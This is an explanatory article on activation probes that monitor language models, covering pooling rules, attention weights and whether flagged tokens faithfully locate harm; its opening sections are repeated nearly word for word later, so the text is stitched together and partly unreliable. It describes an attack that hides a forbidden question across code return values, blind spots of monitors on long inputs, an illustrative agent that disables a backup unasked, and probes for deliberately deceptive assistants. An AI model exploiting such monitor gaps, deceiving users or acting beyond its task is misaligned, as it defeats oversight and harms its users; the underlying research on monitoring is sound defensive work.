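# Do the tokens a learned monitor flags locate the problem?

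## What does a learned monitor compute, and where do its token weights come from?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal state while the model processes text, and outputs a score for how likely the text is to involve misbehaviour or misuse. AI companies run such monitors alongside their chatbots to catch problems such as requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The monitor takes one reading per word or word-piece and has to reduce possibly thousands of readings to a single score. In some designs, training also sets how much each word counts. These weights are easy to display as coloured text, and an analyst who sees three words in red in a flagged conversation will naturally assume the problem is in those words. Whether it is depends on how training sets the weights.

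### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, that vector has 8,192 entries. An activation depends on its own token and on all the tokens before it. For example, the activation at "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans, and the activation at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence it closes. So the information in a token's activation may come from earlier in the text.

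A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a model's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a linear classifier to the features of one layer, without changing the network, to measure how well those features separated the classes. Safety teams now use probes as monitors, largely because they add very little computation. The model already computes the activations to write its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as the classifier takes about 8 billion.

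Training a probe takes labelled examples. Each label usually covers a whole exchange, meaning the user's request and the model's reply, partly because labelling every token would take many times more work. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write interactions and give each one a single grade for whether it could lead to serious harm.

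The other reason is that token labels often have no right answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack in which the user splits a forbidden question across the return values of small functions in a codebase, so that one function returns "How" and another returns "to", and then asks the model to assemble the question and answer it. The exchange is plainly harmful, but it is unclear which of its tokens should be labeled harmful.

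### From many tokens to one score

The simplest probe learns a single vector w in training and scores each token t by the dot product w·hₜ, where hₜ is the activation at that token. The two vectors have the same length, and the dot product multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. A pooling rule then turns the scores of all T tokens into one score for the exchange. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules.

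| Pooling rule | Score of the exchange |
|---|---|
| Mean | the average of w·hₜ over all tokens |
| Last token | w·hₜ at the final token only |
| Maximum | the largest w·hₜ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of w·hₜ over any run of 40 consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | a weighted average of w·hₜ, with larger weights where w·hₜ is itself larger |
| Attention | a weighted average of w·hₜ, with weights from a second trained vector q |

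Each pooling rule depends on an assumption about where the evidence is. Under mean pooling, one alarming token in a long conversation has little effect on the score. Last-token pooling works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to the last token. Under maximum pooling, a single odd token can trigger a flag.

Attention pooling leaves the bet to the training data. For each token it computes a token weight aₜ and a token value vₜ, and then the score s:

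aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

vₜ = w·hₜ

s = Σₜ aₜvₜ + b

The first line is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. It exaggerates differences between the numbers, because adding 1 to q·hₜ multiplies the numerator, exp(q·hₜ), by about 2.7. The bias b shifts every score by the same amount. The sigmoid function then converts s into a probability.

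If four tokens have values 0.2, −0.5, 4.0 and 0.3, mean pooling gives 1.0, last-token pooling 0.3 and maximum pooling 4.0. If q·hₜ equals 2 for the third token and 0 for the others, the third token gets a weight of 0.71, the others get just under 0.10 each, and the attention score (leaving out b) is about 2.8. The weights come from q and the values from w, so a token with a large weight can still add little to the score if its value is near zero.

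Highlighted text can also come from monitors that don't learn token weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a mean-pooled probe and draws its heatmaps, which colour each token by importance, from the token scores before averaging. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains SIREN, a classifier for harmful content, on the average activation of a whole text. It then removes the averaging step and uses the same classifier to score each token separately, with no token labels at any stage.

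For a linear probe, the average of the token scores exactly equals the score of the average activation. This equality fails for SIREN because it computes scores with a small nonlinear neural network. That network was trained on averaged activations, and a single token's activation is a rather different kind of input. SIREN's token scores may still be useful, but good performance on whole texts does not guarantee that they are.

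### Bags and instances

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is an old problem in machine learning in which groups have known labels but their members do not. The group is called a bag and its members are called instances. An early application was predicting drug activity. A molecule can fold into many shapes, and it has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target. Chemists know whether the molecule works but not which shape binds. The standard MIL assumption generalizes this case by treating a bag as positive if it contains at least one positive instance, and negative otherwise. For a monitor, the exchange is the bag and the tokens are the instances.

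The attention version came from medical imaging. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, started from a trade-off between two kinds of existing method. Some methods scored each instance and pooled the scores, which gave interpretable results, though earlier benchmarks had found the instance scores inaccurate. Others pooled the instances' representations and classified the result, which predicted bag labels better but gave no scores for individual instances. Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the representations, with weights from a small two-layer network and a softmax. Their formula is the one above with an extra nonlinear step inside the exponential.

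They presented the weights as useful in themselves. Ideally, they wrote, a positive bag's high weights should fall on the instances that make it positive, and they called the weights a proxy for instance scores. One test used bags of handwritten digits, labelled positive if they contained a 9. In the 13-digit example they printed, the high weights fell on all the nines. Another test used 100 images of colon tissue, cut into small patches each centred on a cell nucleus. An image was positive if it contained any epithelial cells, the type from which colon cancer originates. Attention pooling predicted the image labels better than mean or maximum pooling, and a heatmap of its weights substantially matched the patches that experts had marked as epithelial. They concluded that "the attention weights can be used to create a reliable heatmap".

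The claim was reasonable for those tasks, but it needs separate support for conversations. In the digit bags, the nines are by construction the only thing correlated with the label, so a model that predicts the label well has little else to put weight on. Ilse and colleagues also assumed that instances have no order and do not depend on one another. That is roughly true of patches cut from an image, but not of token activations, because each one mixes in the text before it.

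Safety researchers have adopted the formulation anyway, sometimes outright. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) built OutGuard, a classifier for models that take both images and text. They treat the model's output as the bag and each token's activation as an instance, and they use the gated variant of the Ilse weights, which adds a second trained filter. They say they chose this approach because, as described above, a harmful output does not make every token in it harmful. They also loosen the standard assumption, counting a bag as harmful when enough of its tokens carry harmful signals.

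Two additions to the training objective act directly on the weights. One penalizes spread-out weights. The other treats the most heavily weighted tokens as key and pushes them to resemble each other and differ from the rest. Both make the heatmap crisper, but neither is based on where any harm is located, because OutGuard's training data doesn't include that information.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) applies the same frame to hallucinations, again with tokens as instances. Even a maximum need not single out one token, because the paper's network takes the maximum separately for each feature, and the features that decide the score can come from different tokens throughout the text.

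### Heads, positions and the spread of the weights

The probe of McKenzie and colleagues has one query vector q and one value vector w. In 2025, the research group EleutherAI extended this design to several heads, each with its own query and value vectors and therefore its own set of token weights. The final score is the sum of the heads' outputs. Each head also has a position bias, a trained number that is multiplied by the token's place in the sequence and added to q·hₜ before the softmax. If that number grows without limit, all the weight goes to the final token and the head becomes a last-token probe. If the query is zero and there is no position bias, every token gets the same weight and the head becomes a mean probe. EleutherAI starts training from a zero query.

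Attention probes had mixed results in EleutherAI's tests, even though they include mean and last-token probes as special cases and so should do at least as well as either. EleutherAI trained the probes on two small Gemma models and two collections of classification datasets. On the first collection, which includes jailbreak detection, news topics and product reviews, mean probes generally beat last-token probes. Eight-head attention probes mostly beat mean probes, while single-head attention probes sometimes did better than mean probes and sometimes worse. On the second collection, last-token probes beat mean probes, and attention probes also beat mean probes but did not clearly beat last-token probes.

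The researchers also measured how widely the weights spread, using entropy, which is zero when one token has all the weight and greatest when all tokens share it equally. They divided the entropy by its maximum so that they could compare texts of different lengths. The four-token example above comes out at 0.66. The spread generally rose from one head to two and from two to eight, and it varied a great deal between datasets. The eight-head probe has the accuracy advantage, but it produces eight sets of weights per text, and someone must combine them to make a single heatmap. Those weights are also flatter on average than those of probes with fewer heads.

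Other comparisons give little reason to choose attention pooling for accuracy alone. McKenzie and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Their attention probe, reading layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, had the highest average on development data, above 0.95, but softmax pooling scored slightly higher on the test sets, with the mean close behind. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested four of the pooling rules on complete responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and got 0.982 for the mean, 0.972 for the last token, 0.971 for rolling means and 0.965 for attention. When they scored responses during generation, the attention probe caught 82% of the harmful ones, while the mean and the rolling means each caught 91%.

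McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rules that use every token did best in their tests because whether an interaction is high-stakes often depends on the context that all of its tokens provide. If that is right, many of their flagged interactions have no single place to highlight.

EleutherAI's post gives one example of weights falling on meaningful tokens. On *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of short biographies, the single-head probe put its weight on gender-related words. The dataset labels each biography with the person's occupation and gender, and the post does not state which one the probe was predicting. Gender-related words are the right evidence for gender, but for occupation they could be a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in training data without being what the label means.

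If the probe was trained to predict occupation, there is support for suspecting that it used gendered words as a shortcut. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that deleting pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies was enough to train what it calls an unbiased occupation classifier. That classifier was right 93.7% of the time overall and 89.2% of the time in the group where it did worst. A heatmap looks the same whether a highlighted word is evidence or a shortcut.

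### Pooling over windows in production

Companies that run probes on live traffic have to score very long texts, where a plain softmax over all tokens can leave even a high-scoring token with almost no weight. If the third token of the earlier example, with its q·hₜ of 2, is in a conversation of 10,000 tokens where all the others have a q·hₜ of 0, its weight falls from 0.71 to 0.0007, and a value of 4.0 then adds 0.003 to the score.

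*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies how to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. It reports that attention probes also raise too many false alarms on long inputs. One of its remedies, MultiMax, drops the attention weights when the probe is used and takes the highest token value for each head. Another computes attention-weighted averages inside sliding windows of 10 tokens, rescaling the weights within each window, and scores the text by its highest window. With the second remedy, a token with a tiny share of the overall weight can still dominate the window that sets the score, so a heatmap of the overall weights could miss it. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini.

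The Anthropic probe, part of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, has no token weights when it runs. It scores each token linearly and keeps a moving average of the scores. When the average crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier. A softmax is used only in training, where it gives more weight in the loss to positions where the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens at a time, is high.

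## What does a learned monitor compute, and where do its token weights come from?

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large language model as the model processes text, and outputs a score for how likely the text is to involve misbehaviour or misuse. AI companies run such monitors alongside their chatbots to catch, among other things, requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The monitor takes one reading per word or word-piece, sometimes thousands in total, and combines them into a single score. In some designs, training also determines how much each word counts. These weights are easy to display as coloured text, and an analyst who sees a few words of a flagged conversation in red will naturally assume they show where the problem is. Whether they do depends on how the weights are produced.

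### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It processes them through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, that vector has 8,192 entries. An activation depends on its own token and on everything before it. The activation at "bank" differs depending on whether the earlier text is about rivers or loans, and the activation at a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence it closes. The information in a token's activation may therefore come from earlier in the text.

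A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a linear classifier to the features of one layer, without changing the network, to measure how well those features separated the classes. Safety teams now use probes as monitors, largely because probes need little extra computation, since the model already computes the activations to write its answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model used as the classifier takes about 8 billion per token.

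Training a probe takes labelled examples, and each label usually covers a whole exchange, meaning the user's request together with the model's reply. This is partly because grading every token would take many times more work. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, for example, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write interactions and give each one a single grade for whether it could lead to serious harm.

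The other reason is that there is often no correct way to label individual tokens. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack in which the user scatters a forbidden question across the return values of small functions in a codebase, so that one function returns "How" and another returns "to", and then asks the model to assemble the question and answer it. The exchange is plainly harmful, but it is unclear which of its tokens should be labeled harmful.

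### From many tokens to one score

The simplest probe uses a single vector w, learned in training, that has the same length as an activation. It scores each token t by the dot product w·hₜ, where hₜ is the activation at that token. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. A pooling rule then turns all the token scores into one score for the exchange. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules.

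| Pooling rule | Score of the exchange |
|---|---|
| Mean | the average of w·hₜ over all tokens |
| Last token | w·hₜ at the final token only |
| Maximum | the largest w·hₜ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of w·hₜ over any run of 40 consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | a weighted average of w·hₜ, with larger weights where w·hₜ is itself larger |
| Attention | a weighted average of w·hₜ, with weights from a second trained vector q |

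Each pooling rule depends on an assumption about which tokens contain the evidence. Mean pooling averages away a strong signal from one token in a long conversation. Last-token pooling works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to the final token. With maximum pooling, a single odd token can trigger the monitor.

Attention pooling leaves the bet to the training data. For each token it computes a token weight aₜ and a token value vₜ, and from these the score s:

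aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

vₜ = w·hₜ

s = Σₜ aₜvₜ + b

The first line is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. It exaggerates differences, since each extra point of q·hₜ multiplies the numerator by about 2.7. The bias b adds the same constant to every score. Finally, the sigmoid function converts s into a probability between 0 and 1.

If four tokens have values 0.2, −0.5, 4.0 and 0.3, mean pooling gives 1.0, last-token pooling 0.3 and maximum pooling 4.0. If q·hₜ is 2 for the third token and 0 for the others, the third token gets a weight of 0.71, the other three get just under 0.10 each, and the attention score (leaving out b) is about 2.8. The weights come from q and the values from w, so a token can have a large weight and still hardly change the score.

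A monitor can highlight tokens without learning weights for them. The heatmaps in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which colour each token by its importance, come from a mean-pooled probe and show the token scores before averaging. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains SIREN, a classifier for harmful content, on the average activation of each whole text, then applies the same classifier to each token separately. It uses no token labels at any stage.

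For a linear probe, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation. SIREN uses a small nonlinear neural network, so this equality fails. The network was trained on averages, and a single token's activation is a rather different input. Its token scores may still be useful, but good performance on whole texts does not guarantee that.

### Bags and instances

Learning from labels on groups when the labels of the members are unknown is an old problem in machine learning, called multiple-instance learning (MIL). The group is a bag and its members are instances. An early application was predicting drug activity. A molecule can take many shapes, and it has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target, but chemists may know that the molecule works without knowing which shape binds. More generally, the standard assumption in MIL is that a bag is positive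 if it contains at least one positive instance, and negative otherwise. For a monitor, the exchange is the bag and the tokens are the instances.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) introduced the attention version, with medical imaging in mind, in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. Existing methods involved a trade-off. Some scored each instance and pooled the scores, which made the results interpretable, although earlier benchmarks had found the instance scores inaccurate. Others pooled the instances' representations and classified the result, which tended to predict bags better but gave no instance-level results to interpret. The paper proposed a weighted average of the representations, with weights from a small two-layer network and a softmax. Its weight formula is the one above with an extra nonlinear step inside the exponential.

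They presented the weights as useful in themselves. They wrote that a positive bag's high weights should ideally fall on the instances that make it positive, and they called the weights a proxy for instance scores. One test used bags of handwritten digits, which were positive if they contained a 9. In the printed example, a bag of 13 digits, the weights picked out all the nines. Another test used 100 images of colon tissue, cut into small patches around cell nuclei. An image was positive if it contained any epithelial cells, the type from which colon cancer originates. Attention pooling predicted the image labels better than mean or maximum pooling, and a heatmap of its weights substantially matched the patches with epithelial labels. They concluded that "the attention weights can be used to create a reliable heatmap".

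The claim was reasonable for those tasks, but it does not automatically transfer to conversations. The digit bags are built so that only the nines correlate with the label, so a model that predicts the label well has little else to put weight on. Ilse and colleagues also assumed that instances have no order and do not depend on one another. That is roughly true of patches cut from an image, but not of token activations, since each one mixes in the text before it.

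Safety researchers have adopted the formulation anyway, sometimes explicitly. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) built OutGuard, a classifier for models that take both images and text. They treat the model's output as the bag and each token's activation as an instance, and they use a variant of the Ilse weights that adds a second trained filter. They say they chose this approach because not every token in a harmful output is harmful. They also loosen the standard assumption, counting a bag as harmful when enough of its tokens carry harmful signals.

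Two additions to OutGuard's training objective act on the token weights. One penalizes spread-out weights. The other treats the most heavily weighted tokens as the key ones and pushes them to resemble each other and differ from the rest. Both should make the heatmap sharper, but neither trains the weights to match the location of any harm, because the training labels don't mark it.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) applies the same frame to hallucinations, again with tokens as instances. Even a maximum need not single out one token here, because the network takes the maximum separately for each feature, and the features that decide the score can come from different tokens throughout the text.

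### Heads, positions and the spread of the weights

The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues has one query vector q and one value vector w. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, extended the design in 2025. Its probe has several heads, each with its own query and value vectors and therefore its own set of token weights. The final score is the sum of the heads' outputs. Each head also has a position bias, a trained number times the token's place in the sequence, which is added to q·hₜ inside the exponential. As that number grows without limit, all the weight moves to the final token and the head becomes a last-token probe. With a zero query and no position bias, every token gets the same weight and the head becomes a mean probe. EleutherAI starts training from a zero query.

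EleutherAI got mixed results when it compared attention probes with mean and last-token probes, although attention probes include both older rules as special cases and so ought to do at least as well as either. It trained the probes on two small Gemma models and two collections of classification datasets. On the first collection, which includes jailbreak detection, news topics and product reviews, mean probes generally beat last-token probes. Eight-head attention probes mostly beat mean probes, while single-head ones sometimes did better than mean probes and sometimes worse. On the second collection, last-token probes generally beat mean probes, and attention probes beat mean probes but did not clearly beat last-token probes.

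The group also measured how widely the weights spread, using entropy, which is zero when one token has all the weight and greatest when all tokens share it equally. To compare texts of different lengths, it divided each entropy by the maximum possible for that text. (The four-token example above comes out at 0.66.) The spread generally rose from one head to two and from two to eight, and varied a great deal between datasets. The eight-head probe, which has the accuracy advantage, is awkward to show as a heatmap because its weights are flatter on average and someone has to combine its eight sets of weights for each text first.

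Other comparisons give little reason to choose attention pooling for accuracy alone. McKenzie and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. Their attention probe, reading layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, had the highest average on development data, above 0.95, but softmax pooling did slightly better on the test sets, and the advantage over the mean was small. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested four of the rules on complete responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and got 0.982 for the mean, 0.972 for the last token, 0.971 for rolling means and 0.965 for attention. When they scored responses during generation, the attention probe caught 82% of the harmful ones, while the mean and the rolling means each caught 91%.

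In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the rules that use every token did best. The researchers think this is because whether an interaction is high-stakes often depends on the context that all of its tokens provide. If that is right, many of their flagged interactions have no single high-stakes passage to highlight.

EleutherAI's post contains one example of weights falling on meaningful tokens. On *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of short biographies, the single-head probe put its weight on gender-related words. The dataset labels each biography with the person's occupation and gender, and the post does not state which label the probe was predicting. Those words are the right evidence for gender, but for occupation they could be a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in training data without being what the label means.

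A probe trained to predict occupation may be using gendered words as a shortcut if it highlights them. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that deleting pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies was enough to train an unbiased occupation classifier. That classifier was right 93.7% of the time overall and 89.2% of the time in the group where it did worst. A heatmap looks the same whether the highlighted word is evidence or a shortcut.

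### Pooling over windows in production

Companies that run probes on live traffic face very long texts, where a plain softmax over all tokens can spread the weight so thinly that a relevant token barely affects the score. If the third token of the earlier example, with its q·hₜ of 2, appears in a conversation of 10,000 tokens where all the others have 0, its weight falls from 0.71 to 0.0007, and a value of 4.0 then adds 0.003 to the score.

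*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, reports that attention probes also raise too many false alarms on long inputs. One of its remedies, MultiMax, drops the attention weights when the probe is in use and takes each head's highest token value instead. Another takes a weighted average within each sliding window of 10 tokens, using attention weights rescaled for that window, and scores the text by its highest window. A token with a tiny share of the overall weight can then dominate the window that sets the score, so a heatmap of the overall weights could miss it. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini.

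The Anthropic probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 weights tokens only during training. When it runs, it scores each token linearly and keeps a moving average of the scores. If the average crosses a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier. In training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens at a time, and a softmax gives positions with a high average more weight in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

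### What the labels leave open

Cunningham and colleagues added that weighting because each label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless text and only one later turns harmful, one is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless", so a probe that must match the label at every token ends up at 50% throughout the shared opening. Weighting the loss by the probe's own scores removes the penalty for calling the opening harmless. This is a sensible fix, but it still relies on those scores to find the harmful part, because nobody has marked where the harm begins.

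An attention probe gets its token weights in a similar way, and a little calculus shows how. Write y for the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), p for the probability that the probe currently outputs, and v̄ for the weighted average Σₜ aₜvₜ. With the usual loss, each training step pushes a token's q·hₜ in proportion to

(y − p) · aₜ · (vₜ − v̄)

In a harmful exchange the first factor is positive, so training pushes tokens with above-average values upward, while in a harmless exchange it pushes them downward. The push on the value vₜ is (y − p) · aₜ, so tokens that already have a large weight do the most to shape w. Ilse and colleagues noted this effect and described attention as a filter on the updates. All tokens share one q and one w, so the pushes add up over the whole training set, and weight goes to the kinds of activation that help tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

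The label enters this formula once per exchange, through y, and no term represents the harm's location. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on grading the steps of a model's reasoning from the final outcome alone, describes a resulting drawback of attention pooling: the MIL assumption does not directly constrain the weights, so training can arrive at degenerate solutions.

Suppose every harmful exchange in a training set contains a dangerous passage and a reply that begins "Sure, I can help with that", and no harmless exchange contains either. One probe could put nearly all its weight on the passage, and another on the opening phrase. Both can reach the same loss and accuracy on that data, but their heatmaps would highlight different parts of the conversation.

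## What would it mean for a flagged token to locate the problem?

An analyst who sees a phrase in red usually concludes that the phrase raised the monitor's score and that the misbehaviour is in that phrase. Either conclusion can be true without the other, because the first (faithfulness) is about the monitor and the second (localization) is about the conversation.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to remove duplicate files from a shared folder, and the agent replies, "Done! I removed the duplicates. I also switched off the nightly backup, because it kept restoring them." Nobody asked it to touch the backup. A monitor flags the exchange, and an analyst opens the heatmap to see which tokens it flagged.

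In the good case, "switched off the nightly backup" is highlighted in red, and those tokens did raise the score. The highlight is faithful and localized, and the monitor will probably catch the next agent that switches off a backup.

Suppose that most of the misbehaving transcripts in the training data came from one agent that used many exclamation marks, and the monitor learned to react to those marks. If the heatmap colours "Done!", it is faithful but not localized. It looks broken and doesn't help anyone looking for the harm, but it is useful to an engineer because it shows that the monitor learned a shortcut.

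The same monitor could come with a heatmap that colours the backup phrase, for instance because it displays token weights even though the corresponding values are near zero. That highlight is localized but unfaithful. The analyst reads the red words, finds real misbehaviour there, and trusts the monitor more. The monitor then misses the next agent that switches off a backup in a reply without an exclamation mark. A heatmap that colours the full stop after "duplicates", when the score came from "Done!", is neither localized nor faithful.

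Reading the flagged tokens can show whether they mark the problem, but not whether the monitor's verdict depended on them. The dangerous case, in which the tokens mark the problem but the verdict depended on something else, therefore looks the same as the good one.

### Faithful is not the same as convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction.

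Plausibility is also an imperfect test of localization, because an analyst can be convinced by a highlight that misses the harm or find one that marks it absurd. For example, if a line of code hides a forbidden question, a red highlight on "How" would look absurd to someone who had not yet realized the question was there.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that seeing whether heatmaps help people doesn't test whether they are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users do better with this system because they can spot bad predictions by the highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. By the same logic, a trial in which analysts sorted flagged conversations faster with heatmaps would show that the heatmaps are useful, but not whether they are faithful.

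They also rule out testing faithfulness against hand-marked answers. People mark what the model should have looked at, but an explanation of a mistake should show the mistake. Comparing a heatmap with the spans that annotators consider harmful tests localization. The exclamation-mark monitor would fail that test even if its heatmap were perfectly faithful.

They recommend treating a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter most, and trying to disprove it, for example by erasing those parts. They do not expect any method to pass on every input, because an explanation loses information by simplifying. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. This seems like the right question for monitors, because a heatmap could be trustworthy on requests for malware but worthless on flattery.

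Faithfulness in this sense concerns only the monitor. A probe only reads the language model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the language model acts on it. So even a perfectly faithful highlight is no evidence that the red phrase made the agent misbehave.

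### What the weight leaves out

In an attention probe, each token's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its value, so a heatmap of the weights shows only one of the two factors. Suppose, for simplicity, that a probe has zero bias and reads only four tokens of the agent's reply.

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
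| off | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| duplicates | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.96 |
| backup | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The contributions add up to a score of 0.76. On a heatmap of the weights, "Done" is by far the reddest token and "backup" has hardly any colour. But "Done" contributes 0.06 to the score, while "backup", with a twelfth of the weight, contributes 0.30.

If we delete "Done" from the average, the other three softmax weights keep their proportions and scale up to sum to one. The remaining contributions total 0.70 and the remaining weights 0.40, so the new score is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75. Removing the most highlighted token therefore raises the monitor's probability from 68% to 85%. Deleting "off" instead lowers the score to 0.26/0.75, or about 0.35.

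The general rule follows in two lines. Without token t, the other contributions sum to s − aₜvₜ and the other weights to 1 − aₜ, so the new score s′ and the drop are

s′ = (s − aₜvₜ) / (1 − aₜ)

s − s′ = aₜ(vₜ − s) / (1 − aₜ)

Whether the score falls or rises depends only on whether the token's value is above or below the current score. The weight affects how far it moves. A token whose value happens to equal the score can hold 90% of the weight, and deleting it changes nothing. (With a nonzero bias, the same formula holds once one subtracts the bias from s.)

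Showing contributions instead of weights is an improvement, but it does not fully settle whether a flagged token locates the problem. "Done" has a positive contribution, yet deleting it raises the score by 0.99, because it held 60% of the weight at a value of 0.1 while the other tokens averaged 1.75. Setting its value to zero and keeping its weight would instead lower the score by 0.06. A token's contribution can therefore be positive even when including the token lowers the score.

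A trained system can put most of its weight on a token that adds almost nothing, and language models do this internally. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT, an older language model whose layers also compute weighted sums, gives very large weights to full stops, commas and the separator that marks the end of a passage. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to and found that these tokens generally contributed little. For the separator, large weights tended to go with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69).

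That fits an earlier guess that BERT attends to the separator when there is no useful information to gather from other tokens. Attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere. An attention probe's weights must also sum to one, and it could use a word like "Done" the same way. A picture of a monitor's weights cannot show whether it does this, so it has to be measured.

### A highlight marks a position

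The activation a probe reads at a token carries information from the surrounding text as well as from the token itself. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses the term "context mixing" for this.

One of the paper's test sentences is "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne." The researchers hide "do" and have BERT choose between "do" and "does". Only "pictures", three words earlier, determines the answer. BERT gets such choices right 96% of the time, so the activation at the blank must contain information from the deciding word. BERT's attention weights identified that word less well than random scores did. The researchers identified it better by setting one token's value vector to zero, leaving the attention pattern unchanged, and measuring how far the activation at the blank moved. So an analyst cannot trace a highlight back to its source simply by reading the language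 model's attention weights.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They calculated how sensitive each activation is to each input token and expressed the results as shares. A token's median share of the activation at its own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, 30% of activations depended more on some other token than on the one at their own position.

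Even so, a simple linear map could still recover which token was at a position 93% of the time in the last layer, and most of the mixing came from nearby words. BERT is small and reads text in both directions, so these percentages aren't a reliable guide to a monitor on a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. The general pattern plausibly still applies, with a highlighted position usually related to the words around it and the probe sometimes picking up information there that came from far away.

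This also limits the deletion formula, which removes one reading from the average. Removing the word "backup" from the conversation would also change the activations at every later token, and therefore their weights and values.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, by Nimun Bajwa and Massimo Poesio, gives a clean demonstration of context mixing in a monitor. They trained probes for deception on pairs of transcripts. In each pair, the user asks for a fact and the assistant begins the same true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The only difference is the system prompt, the instructions above the conversation, which calls the assistant honest in one transcript and deceptive in the other. The probe reads only the assistant's words. On a pair held out from training, the heatmaps of the two replies differ, although the replies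 match word for word.

These colours show token scores, not attention weights. But an attention probe computes its weights and values from the same kind of activations, so it could be subject to the same effect.

No word in the deceptive assistant's reply is deceptive. The word responsible for the difference is in the system prompt, and the probe could not flag it because Bajwa and Poesio excluded the system prompt from the tokens the probe reads. They had a good reason, since the prompt practically states the label. But the choice of which tokens a monitor reads determines, before any training, which tokens it can flag.

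They also tested the probes on invented scenarios in which the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the context. In one, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. The answer is identical in both versions, but one system prompt says the shirt is not cotton and the other says it is. Four of the five probes, including the attention probe, distinguished the honest and deceptive versions with an AUROC above 0.95.

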